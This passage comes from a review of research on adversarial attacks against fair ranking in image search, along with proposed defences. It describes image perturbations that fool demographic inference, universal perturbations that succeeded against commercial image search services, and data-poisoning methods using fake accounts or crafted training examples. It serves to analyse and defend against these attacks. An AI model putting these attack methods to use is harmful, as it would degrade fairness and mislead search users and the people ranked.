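In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues repeated the attack with DetConstSort in place of FMMR, using demographic labels from DeepFace and FairFace. η was already high before any images were altered, and it stayed about the same as the share of altered images grew.

The researchers attribute this to inaccurate inferred labels rather than resistance to the attack. They argue that the labels had already made the ranking so unfair that the attack could not make it worse. This agrees with the 2021 study, in which wrong labels alone often brought DetConstSort's lists close to the untreated order. However, the appendix does not show how unfair the untreated order was on the same scale, so it is unclear whether the ranking could have become less fair. The appendix's baseline is also unclear. The main text defines η as a change from the engine's own fair list, which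 would make η zero when no image is altered, so the appendix must be using a different reference list.

Despite this result, the paper's discussion calls it "highly likely" that the attack would succeed against any re-ranker that relies on demographic inference, even very accurate inference. The argument is that an attack that worked on FMMR, which uses no explicit labels, should work even better on a system that uses them. This has some merit, because if an engine labels people with FairFace and the attacker has trained against FairFace, the perturbation does not need to transfer. DetConstSort also has the quotas that the worked example assumes, so wrong labels would affect it as the example describes.

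But it remains a prediction, and the only experiment that could have supported it was uninformative. If FMMR failed because its embeddings became blurred, its failure also provides little evidence about whether an attacker can flip the labels of an accurate classifier. A useful test would need a system whose inferred labels are accurate enough to make its results fairer, so that an attack could reduce that fairness. Such systems seem feasible at least for gender, since Olulana and colleagues found low error rates in a commercial service that infers gender from names. However, an attacker cannot change a label inferred from a name by editing a photograph.

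### Limits of the test collection

The researchers trained and tested the generators on the 8,362 images in the engine's own collection that were not in the fair lists. They did not try photographs from another source, so the study does not show how much using them would weaken the attack.

The experiments also covered only four groups, defined by two skin tones and two genders. Ghosh and colleagues say it is unclear how the attack would perform with more groups, with people who belong to several, or with a very different population. The four groups were uneven in size. No dark-skinned women appeared in the top 40 relevance-sorted results for "tennis player", although some did for "female tennis player". For a group this rare, the measured change depends on how a few photographs are ranked.

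The researchers attacked only an engine they had built, with an index far smaller than a commercial service's. They knew of few companies besides Shopify and LinkedIn that used fair ranking. A commercial engine would have many more candidates for each query, so an attacker could need to alter thousands of images to reach even 20% of them. The engine might also resize or compress photographs before computing embeddings, which could weaken a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values.

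## Defences and real search systems, 2022 to 2026

Ghosh and colleagues say their attack succeeds because an outsider can influence the demographic information behind a fair ranking. They recommend getting this information from the people themselves, with their consent, or from human annotators, whose labels would still need correcting for bias. They also call for models that resist perturbations, and for audit checklists that help developers find weak points before an attacker does.

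Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson argue that companies should adopt fair algorithms, but warn that policymakers may not be able to mandate them safely until the algorithms can withstand attacks. Their experiments give this warning only limited support. They compared attacked fair rankings with fair rankings that had not been attacked, but a legislator would need to know whether an attacked fair ranking is worse than a ranking made without a fair algorithm. If the attack only restores the relevance order, a mandate would be ineffective but do little harm. The 2021 study of inferred labels gives more reason for concern, because some of its re-ranked lists were less fair than the originals.

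Nanda and colleagues had published the code for their attack on classifiers. Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson restricted who could get their code. They did not restrict how recipients could use it, because auditors can use the same attack to test a search engine from outside. Fair ranking was still rare in 2022, so they saw a chance to fix weaknesses before such systems spread.

### Labels that an outsider cannot change

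A hiring platform can ask candidates for their gender and race, and editing a photograph does not change their answers. In *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025) cite LinkedIn as one company that collects data this way, but they expect most people to hesitate. Many candidates will not answer, so platforms have labels only for volunteers, who may differ from everyone else.

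Incomplete labels can still help a platform to check its rankings. Jaenich and colleagues build on a formula that uses the volunteers' labels to correct a classifier's count:

estimated share of women = (c − f) / (t − f)

Here c is the share of all candidates that the classifier labels as women, t is the share of women it labels correctly, and f is the share of men it mislabels as women. The volunteers' data supply t and f. If a list contains 20 women and 80 men, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the classifier labels 16 women and 8 men as women. So c = 0.24, and the estimate is (0.24 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 20%, the true share. Jaenich and colleagues improve on this by running the same query on the labelled volunteers, because people who match one job description may differ from the rest. Their method measured fairness more accurately than earlier ones.

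However, the correction depends on t and f staying the same. If an attacker altered the men's photographs so that f rose to 0.4, the classifier would label 48 people as women. The platform, still using the old f, would estimate the share of women as 0.38 / 0.7 = 54%. The audit would miss the attack and report that women were over-represented.

Self-reporting is much harder to arrange for photographs from the web, because the people in them usually have no contact with the search engine. The other option is human annotators, who will label an altered photograph just as they would the original if the perturbations are invisible. Labelling a whole index would cost too much, but an engine could label only the results for a few sensitive queries. The three queries in the 2022 study returned 330 images, which would require 990 judgments with three annotators per image. New uploads would need labels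 before they could enter the ranking. An engine that uses FMMR would also have to change its re-ranker, which would otherwise ignore these labels.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Developers who lack accurate demographic labels can look for algorithms that tolerate errors in them. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 classifiers. Two had no fairness objective, seven assumed the labels were correct, three allowed for errors in them, and two did not use them at all. The researchers tested the classifiers on four datasets, which covered public health insurance and employment in California, law school admissions, and hospital readmissions of people with diabetes. They flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90% and retrained the classifiers, repeating this ten times at each probability.

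They measured fairness as the average of the gaps between women and men in true positive rate and false positive rate. These gaps can cancel out if they have opposite signs, so a score of zero does not guarantee equal treatment. Four classifiers did consistently well on accuracy and fairness. Two of these were ordinary fair classifiers, which assume that labels are correct, whereas two of the three classifiers designed for noisy labels were often inaccurate.

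Another of the four, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), used no data on people's sex. It trains a second network to find the kinds of examples the classifier most often gets wrong, then gives those examples more weight. On three of the four datasets, it was about as fair as classifiers that used sex labels. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson caution that a developer still needs some demographic data to check whether ARL works in a new setting and keeps working.

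ARL does not use the labels, so flipping them cannot test its resistance to attack. An attacker would alter the data that ARL does use, as the 2022 attack did with FMMR.

Random flips are a weak test even for algorithms that rely on labels. Suppose a classifier mislabels each man as a woman with 20% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it mislabels all of the ten highest-ranked men is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, but an attacker can aim for that outcome. Very high noise levels do not make the test harder. Flipping 90% of the labels amounts to swapping the names of the two groups and then flipping 10%, and the swap makes no difference to an algorithm that treats both groups alike.

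The same limit applies to the ranking method in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*. Mehrotra and Vishnoi assume that the engine knows the probability that each person belongs to each group, and that errors for different people are independent. For every rank k, their method adds up these probabilities and requires

Σ Pᵢ ≤ U × (1 + slack)

where Pᵢ is the probability that person i in the top k belongs to the group, and U is the largest number of its members allowed there. Ten people who each have a 60% chance of being men count as six men. The slack allows for bad luck and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. Subject to these limits, the method looks for the most relevant ranking.

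Mehrotra and Vishnoi proved that the resulting ranking is very likely to stay close to the limits, and that no method can do much better under the same assumptions. But the constants in the proof are so large that, for a list of 25 people, two equally represented groups and a 10% chance of failure, the formula lets a group exceed its limit more than twentyfold. The guarantee therefore rules out nothing for a list this short. In their experiments they used a much smaller margin, which they chose by rule of thumb.

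The experiments were more encouraging. One used Google Images results for 41 occupations in which more than 80% of the pictures showed the same gender. On a scale where 1 means equal representation at every rank checked, the method scored about 0.81, while rankers that used the most likely label scored at most 0.77. It did this even though the classifier's probabilities were inaccurate. More than 75% of the images given a 25% to 50% chance of showing a man did show one. But those errors were not deliberate, and Mehrotra and Vishnoi state that strategic or adversarial errors need a different model. If an attacker made the classifier give ten images of men a 90% chance of showing women, the method would count them as nine women.

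Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking*, use randomness as the remedy. They start from an existing ranking and draw a new one at random, with a probability proportional to

e^(−θd)

where d is the number of pairs that appear in the opposite order from the starting list. A larger θ keeps the new ranking closer to the old one. The method can also draw 15 rankings and keep the best by some chosen criterion. It needs no demographic labels, so it might help groups that the developer has not thought of. Kliachkin and colleagues tested it on German credit records, starting from a list that was roughly fair by age and sex and measuring fairness by housing status, which they hid from every algorithm. They argue that the noise makes results more balanced across attributes, but they prove no fairness guarantee.

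An altered photograph cannot influence the random shuffle, but it can still influence the starting list if that list comes from a re-ranker like FMMR. The shuffle is also unlikely to help people far down a long list. Moving one person from rank 40 to rank 10 reverses 30 pairs. With θ = 0.5, one of the values they tried, a ranking with only that change is about three million (e¹⁵) times less likely than the starting list.

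### Image encoders that resist perturbations

A more direct defence is to make the embeddings harder to change. The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers perturb training images and teach the network to handle them correctly. Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson considered it the most promising defence, but noted that it takes a lot of computation, protects only partially and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

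Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested a version of this on CLIP, a widely used model that gives images and texts comparable embeddings. For each training image x, the method searches for the small perturbation δ that most increases

‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

where φ₀ is the original network and φ is the one in training. It then adjusts φ to reduce this distance. The new network learns to give an altered image almost the same embedding that the old network gave the unaltered one. This requires no labels, and the new network can replace the old one in existing software.

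In the main retrieval test, the researchers classified photographs as safe, borderline or pornographic by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. Ordinary CLIP correctly classified 91.6% of the pornographic photographs, and the robust version 92.2%. The researchers then changed each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale to make pornographic photographs look safe. Ordinary CLIP's accuracy fell to 4.2%, and the robust version's to 75.0%. When the researchers instead altered safe photographs to look pornographic, the robust version classified only 50.6% correctly, and ordinary CLIP 1%. The robust version was also much better under attack at finding photographs of the same landmark, but slightly worse on unaltered images.

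These attackers had an advantage over the one in the 2022 study because they could compute their perturbations directly against the target network, but their pixel limit was slightly smaller than the 10 allowed in 2022.

A robust encoder should help FMMR, because the distance an attack moves a photograph's embedding limits how much it can change the photograph's fairness bonus. If the embedding moves by a distance r, its distance from any fixed point changes by at most r. The bonus adds up differences in distance from two group averages, so altering one photograph can change its bonus by at most 2r. In the earlier example with λ = 0.14, the woman's photograph scored 3.48 and the second man's scored −0.66. If his relevance stayed the same, his bonus would have to rise by 4.14 / 0.86 = 4.8 for his score to overtake hers, so the attack would have to move his embedding by at least 2.4. Adversarial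 training makes such large moves harder, but it does not rule them out.

Croce and colleagues did not test a fair re-ranker or check whether the robust embeddings still separate people by gender and skin tone as well as FMMR needs. Neither Mehrotra and Vishnoi nor Kliachkin and colleagues tested their methods against the 2022 attack.

### Attacks on commercial image search

Feng and Shah (2022), in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, exposed gender bias in four commercial search engines by changing only the query. Changing the query reveals a bias that the engine already has, and it affects only people who type that query. An attacker who alters indexed photographs could affect everyone who searches for an ordinary phrase.

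The best evidence that perturbations work on commercial engines comes from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, by Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025). They used CLIP and public image collections to compute a single pattern that makes any photograph look like a chosen object. The attacker describes the object in words, and the method adjusts the pattern until adding it to photographs moves their CLIP embeddings towards that description and away from descriptions of other things. At every step, it randomly resizes, rotates and shifts the altered pictures so that the pattern does not depend on exact pixel positions.

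Xu and colleagues chose "hen" as the target, added the pattern to 100 photographs and submitted them by hand to four image search services. They had no access to the services' models and sent no trial queries while computing the pattern. They compared their method with four earlier ones.

| Service | Success rate of the new method | Best rate among earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 12% |
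| Baidu | 84% | 23% |
| Taobao | 68% | 16% |
| JD | 79% | 21% |

These rates include results that showed similar objects or related categories as well as hens. When only exact matches counted, the new method still succeeded more than 40% of the time on every service.

Unlike Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson, Xu and colleagues searched by image, so the altered photograph was the query and the engine's index stayed clean. They did not target fairness or try to make one person look like a member of another group, which may be harder than making a monkey look like a hen. They also allowed larger pixel changes, up to 16 instead of 10. But their results weaken one reason for doubting the 2022 attack, which is that perturbations with a chosen target rarely work on unfamiliar models. Their method accepts a written description as its target, so someone could try it with a description of a person.

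The results also bear on whether compression or resizing would protect a real search engine. Xu and colleagues compared image embeddings before and after JPEG compression, blurring and other changes. The embeddings of perturbed photographs were about as stable as those of ordinary ones, so these changes did not reliably expose the perturbation. Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson do not describe using such random changes to train their generators, so their perturbations may be more fragile.

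Stronger defences made the attack less successful but had drawbacks. On small test images, the attack's success rate fell from more than 90% against ordinary classifiers to between 15% and 30% against adversarially trained ones. On larger photographs, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classification cut the success rate from 70.6% to 0.6%. However, it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 69.8% to 32.4%, a loss that a search engine could hardly accept. Xu and colleagues have published their code, so withholding the 2022 code now does less to keep attack tools out of reach.

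### Attacks through the training data

Most later attacks on fairness have again used poisoning. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) attack services, such as shopping or video sites, that learn from users' past choices. They measure unfairness as the difference in average recommendation quality between men and women. This is fairness to the people who receive the recommendations, whereas fair image search concerns fairness to the people who appear in the results.

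Their attacker creates fake accounts, each with a stated gender and a list of items the user supposedly chose. A program picks the gender and adds the items one at a time. Every few steps, it retrains a substitute recommender on the fake accounts and receives a reward that grows with the gap between men and women. The attacker does not know the real recommender's design but can see some or all of its training data, since many sites display users' ratings. The attack increased unfairness on two real datasets, even for recommenders trained to be fair.

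Editing photographs cannot change what a real candidate reports, but an attacker can open accounts and give false answers. A platform that follows the advice to rely on self-reported data would therefore also need to verify that its users are real.

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) poisoned ordinary classifiers by adding examples in which the outcome always matches the group. They proved that enough of these examples will make a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that combines the evidence from each feature separately, decide by group alone. If a lender's records show good credit for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, being a man favours a "good" prediction by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If the attacker adds 100 men labelled "good" and 100 women labelled "bad", with all other features random, the ratio becomes 160 to 40, or 4 to 1. With 900 of each, it is 24 to 1. The random features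 also dilute any real evidence about credit.

The proof assumes an unlimited number of false examples and a classifier that takes the group as an input. When the number of false examples is limited, Chan and Tong use a substitute model to choose the most damaging ones. In tests on four kinds of classifier, their method often caused more unfairness than earlier attacks, with similar or slightly lower accuracy. They focused on classifiers without fairness safeguards.

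Both attacks work only if the operator trains a model on the false data. Screening new accounts or retraining on clean records could therefore stop them. Neither measure would stop the 2022 attack, which does not alter the training data.
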